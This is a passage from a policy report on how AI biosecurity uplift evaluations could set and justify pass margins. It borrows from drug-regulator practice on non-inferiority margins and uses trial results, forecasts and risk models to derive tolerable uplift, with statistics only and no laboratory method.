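To make better use of this information, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which also allowed for differences in skill between participants. The estimated uplift was 1.42 times for a "typical" task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 times for the core sequence (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). These are Bayesian intervals, so the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside them if the model's assumptions are correct. One assumption is that results on one task carry information about the others, which is reasonable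 but makes the estimate less direct than a count of who finished. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

They concluded that the AI models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. This is already a claim about an upper bound, and it is more useful than "no significant difference", but it lacks a definition of "substantially".

### Applying a margin to the trial

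Suppose an evaluator had decided before the trial that the models must not double novices' success rate. The upper bound of 2.62 is above 2 and the lower bound is below it, so the result would be inconclusive. If the rule had been that the models must not triple the success rate, they would have passed. These margins are illustrations, since nobody set a margin before the trial.

The pass at the threefold margin would also have been very fragile. If one more person with the models had finished, both groups would have had five finishers, the upper bound would have been about 3.1, and the result would have been inconclusive. Active Site similarly warns that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

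Hong and colleagues also estimate the difference between success rates at −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to +6.9. The models pass with a margin of 15 points, but the result is inconclusive with a margin of 5 points.

The choice of analysis can also change the verdict. With a margin of 2.5 times, the comparison of how many people finished is inconclusive because its upper bound is 2.62, while the combined analysis of the core sequence passes because its upper bound is 2.35. An evaluator therefore has to fix both the margin and the analysis in advance.

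Passing a margin chosen after the trial proves little on its own, because anyone who knows the upper bound can pick a margin just above it. A developer that always did this would pass every model, however dangerous. The 2.5% limit on false passes applies only when the result has no influence on the margin. Someone with a good independent reason for a threefold margin could still compare it with the published interval, which is why researchers should publish intervals as well as p-values. But other people would have to trust that the result did not affect the choice.

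It is safer to set the margin before the first participant starts. Even someone who knows only that nine of 153 people succeeded, and not which group they were in, can estimate roughly how wide the interval will be and could choose a margin to fit. Some other changes during a trial are harmless if the people analysing the data don't yet know who was in which group. Hong and colleagues made such a change after the laboratory work ended, when they lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success because they had given participants less DNA than the original target required.

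### Differences and ratios

For the trial's individual tasks, the conclusion depends heavily on whether the margin is a difference or a ratio. The table compares each result with two illustrative margins, a 15-point difference and a twofold ratio. None of the six differences was statistically significant.

| Task | Success without and with models | Difference in points (95% interval) | 15-point margin | Ratio (95% interval) | Twofold margin |
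|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 7%, 5% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | Pass | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Inconclusive |
| Growing cells | 55%, 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | Inconclusive | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | Pass |
| Assembling DNA | 18%, 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | Pass | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | Pass |
| Producing virus | 12%, 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | Inconclusive | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | Inconclusive |
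| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78%, 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | Inconclusive | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | Pass |
| Measuring RNA | 7%, 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | Pass | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | Inconclusive |

The two margins give the same verdict on only two of the six rows. Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline, the success rate without the models. When 7% of people succeed on their own, a 15-point margin allows a rise to 22%, which is more than triple the baseline. When 55% succeed on their own, the same margin allows a rise to 70%, which is only about a quarter above the baseline.

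The twofold margin has the opposite problem. No model can double a success rate of 55%, so an evaluator learns almost nothing from the pass on growing cells. The same is true of the warm-up task. Anthropic's fivefold limit for Claude Opus 4 had the same flaw.

A margin set in percentage points also allows more relative uplift if the baseline is lower than the evaluator expected. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. At that baseline, a 15-point margin would have limited the completion rate to less than 1.8 times the baseline. At the actual baseline of 6.6%, the same margin would have allowed a rate nearly 3.3 times the baseline.

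When the baseline is very low, the same data can look like a new capability on the ratio scale and an acceptable increase on the difference scale. If four of the 77 people with the models had finished and nobody in the other group had, the interval for the ratio would have no upper limit, so the models would fail with any ratio margin. The interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +13 percentage points, so the models would still pass with a 15-point margin.

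Neither the difference nor the ratio is always the right scale. The difference matters if the concern is how many more people could cause harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. But success is much more common in a supervised laboratory than in a real attack, so a small difference in the laboratory doesn't directly imply a small difference in the world. A ratio may carry over better, though this is also an assumption.

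For rare and severe harms, a difference margin alone is risky because an increase of a few percentage points can be a large relative increase. One option is to require a pass on both scales, for example less than double the baseline and less than 10 percentage points above it. The ratio limit then prevents large relative increases at low baselines, and the difference limit prevents large absolute increases at high ones, but a low baseline requires a very large trial. Whichever scale evaluators choose, they should write down what they will do if the baseline differs from what they expected. Later sections discuss how to choose the size of the margin.

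### A study with a clearer effect

In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose by 12 points, from about 5% to just over 17%, so the ratio of success rates was about 3.4.

These models fail with a twofold margin on the odds, because the whole interval is above 2. They still fail if the evaluator converts the odds to accuracy, assuming a 5% baseline, because the interval then runs from about 2.4 to 5.3 times the baseline. A threefold margin gives an inconclusive result on either scale. So does a 15-point margin on the difference in accuracy, because that interval runs from roughly 7 to 22 points.

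The observed difference of 12 points is below a 15-point margin, so a much larger study with the same average result could pass, even though the models more than tripled novices' accuracy. An evaluator who thought that unacceptable would need a smaller margin or one expressed as a ratio.

The overall figure hides large differences between tests. With the models, accuracy rose from 5% to 28% on the virology exam and from 10% to 41% on a test about handling human pathogens. But on a long exercise in designing a virus, people without the models scored 58% and people with them scored 53%, which Zhang and colleagues describe as statistically similar.

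The lack of a significant difference in that exception is also a poor reason to call the models safe for this kind of work. Only about 15 people attempted the exercise. All of them received the scientific paper containing the key method, which left the models less to contribute, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

The two trials don't contradict each other, because finding the right answers and doing the work by hand are different tasks. The laboratory trial is closer to the question of whether novices could make a virus, but it had only nine successes. The computer study measured uplift more clearly, on tasks that are further from the harm. A pass in the laboratory trial would not override a fail in the computer study unless the evaluator had decided beforehand that the laboratory result would take precedence.

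## How drug regulators justify a margin

The margins applied to the Active Site trial, such as 15 points or a doubling, were illustrations without a supporting argument. A drug company has to justify its margin to a regulator. When a trial tests whether a new drug works, the company starts from how well the existing drug did in earlier trials. Those earlier results help much less when a trial tests whether a drug causes harm, because someone has to decide how large an increase in harm is acceptable.

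### M1 and M2

Suppose an existing drug cures 40% of patients and a placebo cures 30%. A new drug whose cure rate is 10 percentage points lower than the existing drug's is no better than the placebo, so a trial has to rule out a loss that large to show that the new drug works at all. The FDA calls this amount M1, the whole effect that the existing drug can be relied on to have in the new trial.

Ruling out a loss as large as M1 shows only that the new drug keeps some of the old one's benefit, possibly very little. The FDA therefore usually wants a smaller margin, M2, the largest loss of effect that is clinically acceptable. If doctors think the new drug must keep at least half of the benefit, M2 is 5 points.

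The FDA is stricter about M1 than about M2 because M1 is estimated from data, while M2 is a judgement. It would rarely accept a trial that fails to rule out M1, just as it would rarely accept a placebo trial with a non-significant result. But if a company planned to rule out a loss of more than 50% of the old drug's effect and could only rule out a loss of more than 52%, the FDA might still accept the trial. M2 can never be larger than M1, even when doctors think a larger loss would not matter to patients, because a trial with that margin would not show that the drug works.

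The approval of reteplase, which dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, is a simple example. The existing drug, streptokinase, reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points in the pooled results of all its placebo-controlled trials. The lower bound of the 95% interval, 2.1 points, became M1 as a conservative estimate of the effect. On clinical grounds, the new drug was allowed to lose no more than half of this benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of that size, and the FDA approved the drug. A "clinically acceptable" loss is not necessarily trivial, since a margin of 1.05 points allows about ten extra deaths per thousand patients.

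The arithmetic is a little different for ratios. The maker of ximelagatran, a new drug for preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, compared it with warfarin. Across six earlier trials, patients on warfarin had 0.361 times as many strokes and related events as patients on placebo (95% interval 0.248 to 0.527). M1 was 1/0.527, or 1.898, which is the increase in risk from going without warfarin, expressed as a multiple, at the end of the interval least favourable to warfarin. Half of an effect on a ratio scale is its square root, so M2 was 1.378.

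In the new trial, patients on ximelagatran had 1.39 times the risk of those on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. An ordinary test would have found no significant difference between the two drugs. But 2.12 is above both margins, so the trial did not even show that ximelagatran was better than a placebo.

Sometimes no margin can be justified. By 1993, six large trials had tested whether aspirin prevents deaths after a heart attack. Five had results in aspirin's favour, but in the largest, with about 4,500 patients, slightly more people died on aspirin than on placebo. The pooled ratio was 0.86 with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08, which includes 1, meaning no effect, so there was no reliable benefit from which to derive M1. The FDA concludes that a company cannot use aspirin as the comparator in a non-inferiority trial of this kind. It also cannot drop the largest trial from the calculation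 just because the result was inconvenient.

### Combining the old trials with the new one

The FDA recommends a procedure called the fixed-margin method, or the 95%-95% method, because it uses two 95% intervals. The EMA explains it in its draft guideline with an invented example, in which higher scores are better:

1. Pool the earlier placebo-controlled trials. The existing drug beat placebo by 13 points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 16.
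2. Take the lower end of the interval, 10, as the largest possible margin.
3. Decide how much of the effect to preserve. To keep 60% of 10 points, the new drug may lose at most 4, so the margin is 4.
4. Run the new trial and calculate the interval for the new drug minus the existing one. The new drug passes if the whole interval is above −4. In the example it runs from −1 to 11, so the drug passes.

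The 60% is a minimum. A loss of 4 points leaves 69% of the existing drug's effect if the true effect is 13 points, and 75% if it is 16. However, all of this depends on the constancy assumption, which is that the existing drug still works as well as it did in the old trials.

The synthesis method combines the old and new results in a single calculation. The new drug beat the existing one by 5 points, and the existing one had beaten placebo by 13, so the estimated benefit of the new drug over placebo is 18. Both methods give that estimate but calculate its uncertainty differently. The standard error was 1.53 in the old trials and 3.06 in the new one. The fixed-margin method in effect adds these. The synthesis method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is the usual rule for independent errors and always gives a smaller total.

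| | Fixed margin | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the benefit over placebo | 4.59 | 3.42 |
| 95% interval for the benefit over placebo | 9.0 to 27.0 | 11.3 to 24.7 |
| Lead over the existing drug needed to show that 60% is preserved | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The last row is this report's own calculation from the EMA's figures. On the same data, a new drug that beat the existing one by 1.5 points would pass under the synthesis method but fail under the fixed-margin method.

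The two methods' error rates also measure different mistakes. Under the fixed-margin method, a new drug that is truly worse than the existing one by exactly 4 points will pass 2.5% of the time. That rate treats the margin as given and doesn't account for the possibility that chance made the existing drug look better in the old trials than it was, so it is not the probability of passing a drug that is no better than placebo. The synthesis method is designed to keep the error rate at 2.5% after allowing for chance in both the old trials and the new one.

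The fixed-margin method is usually more cautious than synthesis. If the margin in the example were the full 10 points and the existing drug's effect had not changed, a drug no better than placebo would pass only about 0.4% of the time. The FDA regards the extra caution as an allowance for small changes in that effect. It generally wants the fixed-margin method for M1 and accepts synthesis for M2. The EMA might accept synthesis for showing that a drug beats placebo, if the company justifies it well. It also warns that nobody knows before the new trial how much extra caution the fixed-margin method will provide, so preserving a set fraction of the effect may still be necessary.

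Another limitation of the synthesis method matters more for anyone setting a limit on harm. A company using it can specify only what fraction of the old drug's effect to preserve. It cannot set the margin as an amount, such as 4 points or ten deaths per thousand, and argue that this amount is acceptable to patients. A margin with a clinical justification therefore requires the fixed-margin method.

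### What counts as a clinical reason

The EMA separates two uses of a margin in its draft. If a company only needs to show that its drug beats placebo, the statistical argument from old trials matters most. To claim that the drug is not unacceptably worse than the existing one, the company also needs a clinical reason for the margin, based on the disease and on patients' experience of it.

Preserving a set fraction of the existing drug's effect is not enough to justify a margin. Suppose that 20% of patients recover from an infection without treatment and 90% recover with the existing drug. The effect is 70 points, and preserving half of it would allow a new drug with which only 55% recover. Few doctors would call that acceptable. The EMA likewise says that a drug's large effect does not make it acceptable for patients to lose a large part of it. The company has to explain what the loss would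 mean for patients.

The EMA suggests that a company can support its margin by citing earlier trials in the same field in which experts judged a difference of a given size to be irrelevant. The company can also consult specialists or patients' representatives, especially if such trials are scarce. The margin should be considerably smaller than the effect of the weakest treatment that doctors still regard as effective, and smaller than the minimal clinically important difference, which is roughly the smallest change that matters to a patient.

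The EMA wants the margin fixed in advance, so a company whose superiority trial fails can rarely reinterpret it as a non-inferiority trial.

The EMA also says that it is not good practice for a company to start from the number of patients it can afford, calculate the smallest margin that a trial of that size could rule out, and then look for a reason to call that margin acceptable. If no feasible trial can rule out a clinically relevant difference, the company should acknowledge that it cannot demonstrate what it set out to show.

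The FDA is more accommodating. It explains that M2 is often half of M1 partly because a smaller margin would make trials impractically large. The required number of patients rises roughly with the inverse square of the margin, so preserving 75% of an effect instead of 50% halves the margin and requires about four times as many patients. The FDA also allows a wider margin if the new drug has other advantages, such as fewer serious side effects. The EMA does not let companies plan a wider margin based on expected advantages. It prefers that they demonstrate the advantages separately, so that regulators can weigh them against any loss of effectiveness.

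The EMA's position is better for a safety decision. A margin that depends on the budget reflects what the sponsor can afford, but readers who see only that the drug "met its margin" will take that as a claim about patients. The FDA's approach has a practical advantage, because a trial with an imperfect margin is often more informative than no trial. But a company can run the trial it can afford and publish the confidence interval without calling the result a pass.

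The EMA's rules were still a draft in August 2026, after the consultation had closed, according to the agency's web page for the *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). The EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) lists the guideline as ongoing work and gives no completion date.

Practice has often fallen short of these standards. Systematic reviews of published non-inferiority trials have found that many papers give no justification for the margin, and that trials paid for by a drug's maker nearly always succeed. Margins that are too generous could explain the high success rate, but there are other possible reasons. Companies choose which drugs to test, often ones that closely resemble the comparator, and failed trials may go unpublished. Still, when a paper doesn't justify its margin,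 readers can't tell whether the drug passed because it works well or because the margin was too generous.

YHEC (2021), a health economics consultancy in York, compared several regulators' guidance on margins and found that the bodies that assess whether health services should pay for treatments, apart from Germany's, had published little.

### Is M2 too subjective?

Statisticians who work for drug companies objected to M2 when the FDA proposed it in a 2010 draft. Their European federation, EFSPI, argued in *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"* that M2 depends on clinical judgement, so companies with different advisers will arrive at different margins. EFSPI also asked whether M2 would have to be zero when the outcome is death, since it is hard to see how any loss could then be acceptable.

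EFSPI also saw a double standard in requiring a drug tested against an existing treatment to preserve perhaps half of that treatment's effect, when a drug tested against placebo has to show only that its effect is above zero. It argued that the choice of trial design does not justify the stricter requirement, though the existence of an effective treatment might. It wanted the FDA to drop M2 and ask only for M1.

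The FDA kept M2 in the final version of its guidance. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reported that companies had called the definition vague and subjective, and that the FDA did not provide a new one. The FDA defended the principle by arguing that if it is wrong to deny trial patients an effective drug by giving them a placebo, it is also wrong to approve a new drug that loses most of the benefit. It cited a 1995 policy under which a new treatment for a life-threatening or dangerous contagious disease must be as effective as the approved alternatives.

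The FDA responded to concerns about subjectivity by treating M2 flexibly. For example, two trials compared the cancer drug Xeloda with a standard treatment for advanced bowel cancer, aiming to show that Xeloda lost no more than half of that treatment's effect on survival. One trial ruled out a loss of more than 39%, but the other ruled out only a loss of more than 90%. The FDA relaxed the criterion because there were two trials. It also took into account that tumours responded significantly more often to Xeloda and that the two treatments were chemically very similar.

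EFSPI is right that M2 is subjective, but dropping it would not remove the judgement. A regulator that asked only for M1 would be judging that patients can lose almost all of the old drug's benefit, which is much odder than requiring the new drug to keep half of it. A better remedy for subjectivity is to make companies write down their reasons, as the EMA does, so that others can dispute them. Flexibility is harder to defend. It may have been sensible for Xeloda, but a margin that can change after the results are in gives less protection against wishful thinking.

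### A margin for harm: the diabetes rule

A safety margin against placebo has no M1, because there is no earlier benefit to preserve. The EMA says the margin should be justified clinically, for example by an acceptable increase in risk. The best-known example is an FDA rule for diabetes drugs that lasted from 2008 to 2020.

Companies had won approval for diabetes drugs by showing that they lowered blood sugar, which was expected to prevent complications. Several of the drugs then seemed to harm the heart. In trials of muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients (1.47%) died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 (0.67%) in the comparison groups. A combined analysis of 42 trials suggested that another drug, rosiglitazone, increased heart attacks by 43%.

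The usual approval trials were poorly suited to finding such harm. The FDA (2018) reported that between 3% and 13% of patients in the main saxagliptin trials had a history of coronary artery disease, and that the liraglutide trials excluded people with significant heart disease. Healthier patients have fewer heart attacks, so the trials had few to compare.

In 2008 the FDA asked its advisers what increase in risk a company should have to rule out. Most thought that an upper bound between 1.2 and 1.4 was reasonable for the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events such as heart attacks occur in two groups. A hazard ratio of 1.3 means that they occur at a rate 30% higher. The rule itself, in the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), had two stages:

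- Before applying for approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% interval was below 1.8.
- If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8 and the drug was otherwise worth approving, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to bring it below 1.3.

If the first set of data already put the upper end below 1.3, a further trial was generally unnecessary. Companies also had to include patients at higher risk, and an independent committee had to classify possible heart attacks and strokes without knowing who had taken the drug.

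The FDA set out no calculation behind 1.8 or 1.3. The lower figure is in the middle of its advisers' range. The higher one looks like a compromise between safety and delay, because the amount of evidence needed rises steeply as the margin shrinks. The precision of a hazard ratio depends mainly on the number of events, not the number of patients. If the drug truly makes no difference and the two groups are of equal size, the number of events needed for a 90% chance of passing is about

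4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln margin)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this formula.

| | Before approval | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound must be below | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Events needed | 122 | about 610 |
| Highest observed ratio that still passes | 1.26 | 1.11 |

The first figure matches the design of SUSTAIN-6, which tested semaglutide before its approval. The trial was designed to rule out 1.8 and to continue until at least 122 events had occurred. It enrolled 3,297 people, most of whom already had cardiovascular disease, and followed them for about two years. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 122 events take about 6,100 patient-years of follow-up and 610 events take more than 30,000. With a margin of 1.3 before approval, companies would have needed far larger or longer trials before any patient could buy the drug. Under the compromise, a company could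 sell a drug for years while the data were still compatible with, say, a 70% increase in risk.

The FDA warned that an observed risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound of its confidence interval was below 1.8. The interval would then start at about 1.25 or higher, so the drug would have met the margin despite a statistically significant increase in risk.

### What the diabetes trials found

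By 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the rule, and the FDA reported that none had shown excess cardiovascular risk. Some drugs reduced cardiovascular risk. SUSTAIN-6, planned only to rule out serious harm, found significantly fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths with semaglutide. A later trial followed 17,160 people taking dapagliflozin or a placebo for a median of 4.2 years. The hazard ratio for these events was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.03, so the drug met the 1.3 margin but did not significantly reduce them.

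The larger trials also corrected a false impression from small ones. According to MDedge, a medical news site, early data on saxagliptin suggested that it cut cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes by 56%, but only 41 patients had experienced one of these events. The full trial had 16,492 participants, nearly 80% of them with established cardiovascular disease. It found neither excess risk nor the large benefit seen earlier.

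In these trials, patients on placebo could take other diabetes drugs, and doctors could adjust everyone's treatment. The trials therefore measured what the new drug added to ordinary care. That was what mattered in practice, but differences in the other treatments could also have affected the result.

A drug could fall well within the margin for cardiovascular risk and still have a serious side effect, because the margin applies only to that outcome. Canagliflozin reduced the combined rate of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes, but MDedge notes that it also increased the risk of amputation.

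The FDA had applied the rule to every new diabetes drug, even when early trials gave no cause for concern. In 2018 it asked its advisers whether to continue doing so. In March 2020 the FDA (2020) announced a draft that replaced the rule. *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs* (Mezher, 2020) described the new approach as looking beyond cardiovascular risk and noted that none of the trials had found an increase in that risk.

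That record was a good reason to reconsider a costly requirement, but it does not show that the requirement was useless. Companies may have abandoned riskier drugs early because they knew that a large heart trial was coming. The trials also found benefits that companies might not otherwise have looked for.

By contrast, the rheumatoid arthritis drug tofacitinib failed its safety trial. The trial, ORAL Surveillance, compared it with an older class of drugs in patients aged 50 or over who had at least one risk factor for heart disease. Tofacitinib missed the margins for both major cardiovascular events and cancer. The increase in cancer was statistically significant. The increase in cardiovascular events was not, but the upper bound of its confidence interval was above the margin. The FDA strengthened the drug's warnings and restricted its use.

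## Deriving a margin for a dangerous capability

The FDA published no calculation behind its limits for diabetes drugs. AI evaluators who want a better-supported margin could identify help that would clearly be dangerous, such as teaching by an expert, and require that the model provide much less. They could also decide how much extra harm is tolerable and work out how much uplift would cause it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar choice for capability thresholds in general, which evaluators can base on what attackers can already do or on an unacceptable level of risk.

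The expert's help would play the part of M1, and the calculation from harm would play the part of M2.

### An expert tutor as M1

In a drug trial, M1 is the existing drug's reliable effect. Its counterpart here would be an amount of help that nobody would want attackers to have, and a good candidate is the help an expert tutor could give. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) notes that people learn many of the skills for building a virus through practice and from mentors. It estimates that about 20% of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could make a known virus, compared with about 1% of science graduates. Help that closed much of this gap would be dangerous.

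Suppose 130 novices have only the internet, and 13 of them succeed (10%). Another 130 also have an expert tutor, and 52 succeed (40%). The tutor's effect is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 20 to 40. The evaluator follows the FDA's practice and uses the lower bound as M1, which is 20 points. If the model may give at most half as much help as the tutor, the margin is 10 points. A third group works with the model, and the model passes if the upper confidence bound on its uplift is below 10 points.

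This method is attractive because it doesn't require an estimate of how many attacks there will be or how many people they will kill. Its weak point is the fraction, because no one has shown that half a tutor's help is safe, and there is good reason to doubt it. A model can help thousands of people at once, while a human tutor can teach only a few and an attacker first has to find one who is willing. A smaller effect per person could therefore do more harm in total.

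The method also gives developers an incentive to hire an excellent tutor. A better tutor has a larger effect, which increases the margin and makes the test easier to pass, so someone other than the developer should choose the tutor.

The tutor is therefore more useful as an upper limit. A model that might help as much as an expert tutor should not pass, whatever the other evidence. The margin should be based on the harm, and as with drugs, M2 should never exceed M1.

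### Working back from tolerated harm

Suppose that society will accept at most R times as many successful attacks as there would be without the model. Let f be the fraction of attempts that would use the model, and U the uplift as a ratio. The attempts without the model succeed as often as before, and the others succeed U times as often. The total number of successes is then multiplied by

(1 − f) + f × U

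This must be no larger than R, which gives the limit on uplift:

U ≤ 1 + (R − 1) / f

If half of all attempts would use the model and successes may rise by at most 50%, f is 0.5, R is 1.5 and the margin is twofold. For example, without the model, 1,000 attempts with a 1% chance of success produce 10 successes on average. If 500 of those attempts use the model and their chance of success doubles to 2%, they produce 10 successes, and the 500 unaided attempts still produce 5. The total is 15, which is 50% more than without the model.

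A useful model may also encourage people to try. If the number of attempts that use it rises by a quarter, the margin has to be divided by 1.25, so it falls from 2 to 1.6. If the number doubles, the margin falls to 1, and no uplift is acceptable.

The table gives the margin for other illustrative values, assuming no extra attempts.

| Attempts that would use the model | Successes may rise by 10% | By 50% | By 100% |
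|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

If the tolerated increase were zero, the margin would be 1, and a model could pass only by making people worse at the task. Whoever sets R therefore has to accept some increase in harm in return for the model's benefits, or give up on using this method to show that a model is acceptable.

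The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Attackers who would use the model are as likely to succeed without it as other attackers are. If they are not, f should be their share of successes, not of attempts. Suppose that novices make half of the attempts but achieve only a tenth of the successes. If only they used the model, f would be 0.1 and the margin would be 6. If the users were skilled attackers with 90% of the successes, it would be about 1.6.
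- The model helps real attackers by the same ratio as it helps people in the trial.
- Each successful attack does as much harm as before. If attacks with the model were also 20% more harmful, the margin of 1.6 would fall to about 1.3.
- The value of f matches the way the developer releases the model. Vetting customers should lower it, and letting anyone download the model should raise it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the estimated harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's service, less than 1 if access is restricted, and possibly more than 1 if the model is free to download. The same model could therefore pass for a restricted release and fail for an open one.

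In the tutor example, the success rate without help was 10%, so a margin of 1.6 would allow a rise of 6 percentage points. This is well below the 20-point ceiling and stricter than a margin set at half the tutor's effect.

### What a forecasting survey implies

The best available evidence on how uplift relates to harm is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the risk that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. To count as large, the outbreak had to kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%.

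The respondents then considered a hypothetical repeat of Active Site's laboratory trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without, the median forecast rose to 0.7%. Parry and colleagues describe this as a twofold increase in risk from a fivefold uplift. If 50% of people with models succeeded, the median forecast was 1.3%.

In the formula, a fivefold uplift doubles the number of successes if f is 0.25. Using the unrounded increase, from 0.3% to 0.7%, f is about 0.33. The 50% scenario gives about 0.37, if 5% again succeed without models. These values are fairly close, so the forecasts rise roughly linearly with uplift, as the formula assumes. For a tolerated increase of 50%, they imply a margin between about 2.4 and 3. The upper bound in the real Active Site trial was 2.62, so the models would pass with a margin of 3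 but get an inconclusive result with a margin of 2.4.

These values of f should not be taken literally. The forecasts cover laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots, and respondents may have allowed for extra attempts. They may also have treated a striking trial result as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general. The forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the first survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, after respondents had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, but forecasts can converge without becoming more accurate.

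The survey is also a reason not to leave such estimates to subject experts alone. The virologists' median prediction was that 30% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models would finish, far more than did. The superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, much closer to the actual results. The samples were small, so the difference between the virologists and the superforecasters is uncertain.

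A fivefold margin looks generous in light of the survey. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning trials to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and they give fivefold as an example without deriving it from harm. That may be a reasonable placeholder for planning a trial. Using it as a pass mark would mean accepting a doubled risk of a major outbreak if the median forecaster is right. It would also mean accepting three times as many successful attacks if f is 0.5.

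### What the risk models imply

Righetti goes further and estimates deaths. He considers attacks by individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic, and multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with the relevant education and money
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who would also overcome the obstacles outside it, such as avoiding detection
- the share who would try
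- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He then supposes a trial finds that a model raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, from about 1% to 11%. The model also helps them write attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. In this scenario, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

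The increase of 10 points is the same as the margin from the tutor example. There it doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, but from a baseline of 1% it is an elevenfold increase. So a margin that seems modest, at half of a tutor's effect, could permit a level of help that Righetti considers severe enough to need new safeguards. If deaths rose in proportion to uplift, each percentage point would add about 1,200 expected deaths a year, and a regulator unwilling to accept more than that would need a margin of 1 point. This estimate is rough because Righetti's scenario also includes the help with planning and some benefit to people with doctorates.

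Part of his increase comes from assuming that graduates become twice as likely to attempt an attack once a model makes success more likely. A rough calculation from his central estimates suggests that without the extra attempts, the yearly risk would be 0.6% to 0.7% instead of 1.0%. An uplift trial cannot measure how a model changes the number of attempts, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

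*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for building a risk model, applied here to cybersecurity. Modelers choose representative attacks, break each one into parts such as the number of attackers and the chance of success at each stage, and estimate the harm without AI. Next they pick indicators of what an AI model can do, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how a given score would change each part. Finally, they combine the estimates by simulation to get a range for the total harm. An evaluator could run the same calculation backwards, starting from a tolerable level of harm and finding the score or uplift that would keep the total below it.

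The inputs are still mostly judgement. In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The estimates for the other scenarios came from language models instead of experts. Anterola and colleagues work through a full calculation for cyberattacks but describe their inputs as illustrative. For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a number.

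### Are the estimates too uncertain?

That conclusion is a serious objection to deriving a margin from harm. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) gives some of the reasons. Biological data are uncertain and vary from place to place, and much laboratory skill is hard to describe or measure. Estimates from Righetti's reviewers spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of people able to make a virus, two for the probability of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths.

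A margin expressed as a ratio avoids some of this, because the number of attacks and the deaths from each one cancel out of the formula. Both still matter when someone chooses R, however. Righetti's 90% range for deaths without AI help runs from 146 to 35,000 a year, so a 50% increase could mean anywhere from 73 to 17,500 extra deaths a year. A regulator might accept the lower figure but not the higher one.

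Another reply is to use cautious values for whatever is uncertain, as the FDA does for M1, but combining several cautious values can make the margin too strict. Suppose that between 20% and 80% of attempts would use the model, that the number of those attempts would rise by between 0% and 50%, and that a 50% rise in successes is acceptable. The most cautious combination gives a margin of 1.08, which hardly any trial could be large enough to meet. The least cautious gives 3.5. Simulation, as in Murray and colleagues' method, can be used to choose a margin between these. If all values in both ranges are equally likely, the median margin is about 1.6, and there is a 90% chance that the right margin is above about 1.3. An evaluator could choose 1.3, which is cautious but doesn't assume the worst value for every uncertain quantity.

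Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must already leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers' own frameworks often leave out this margin.

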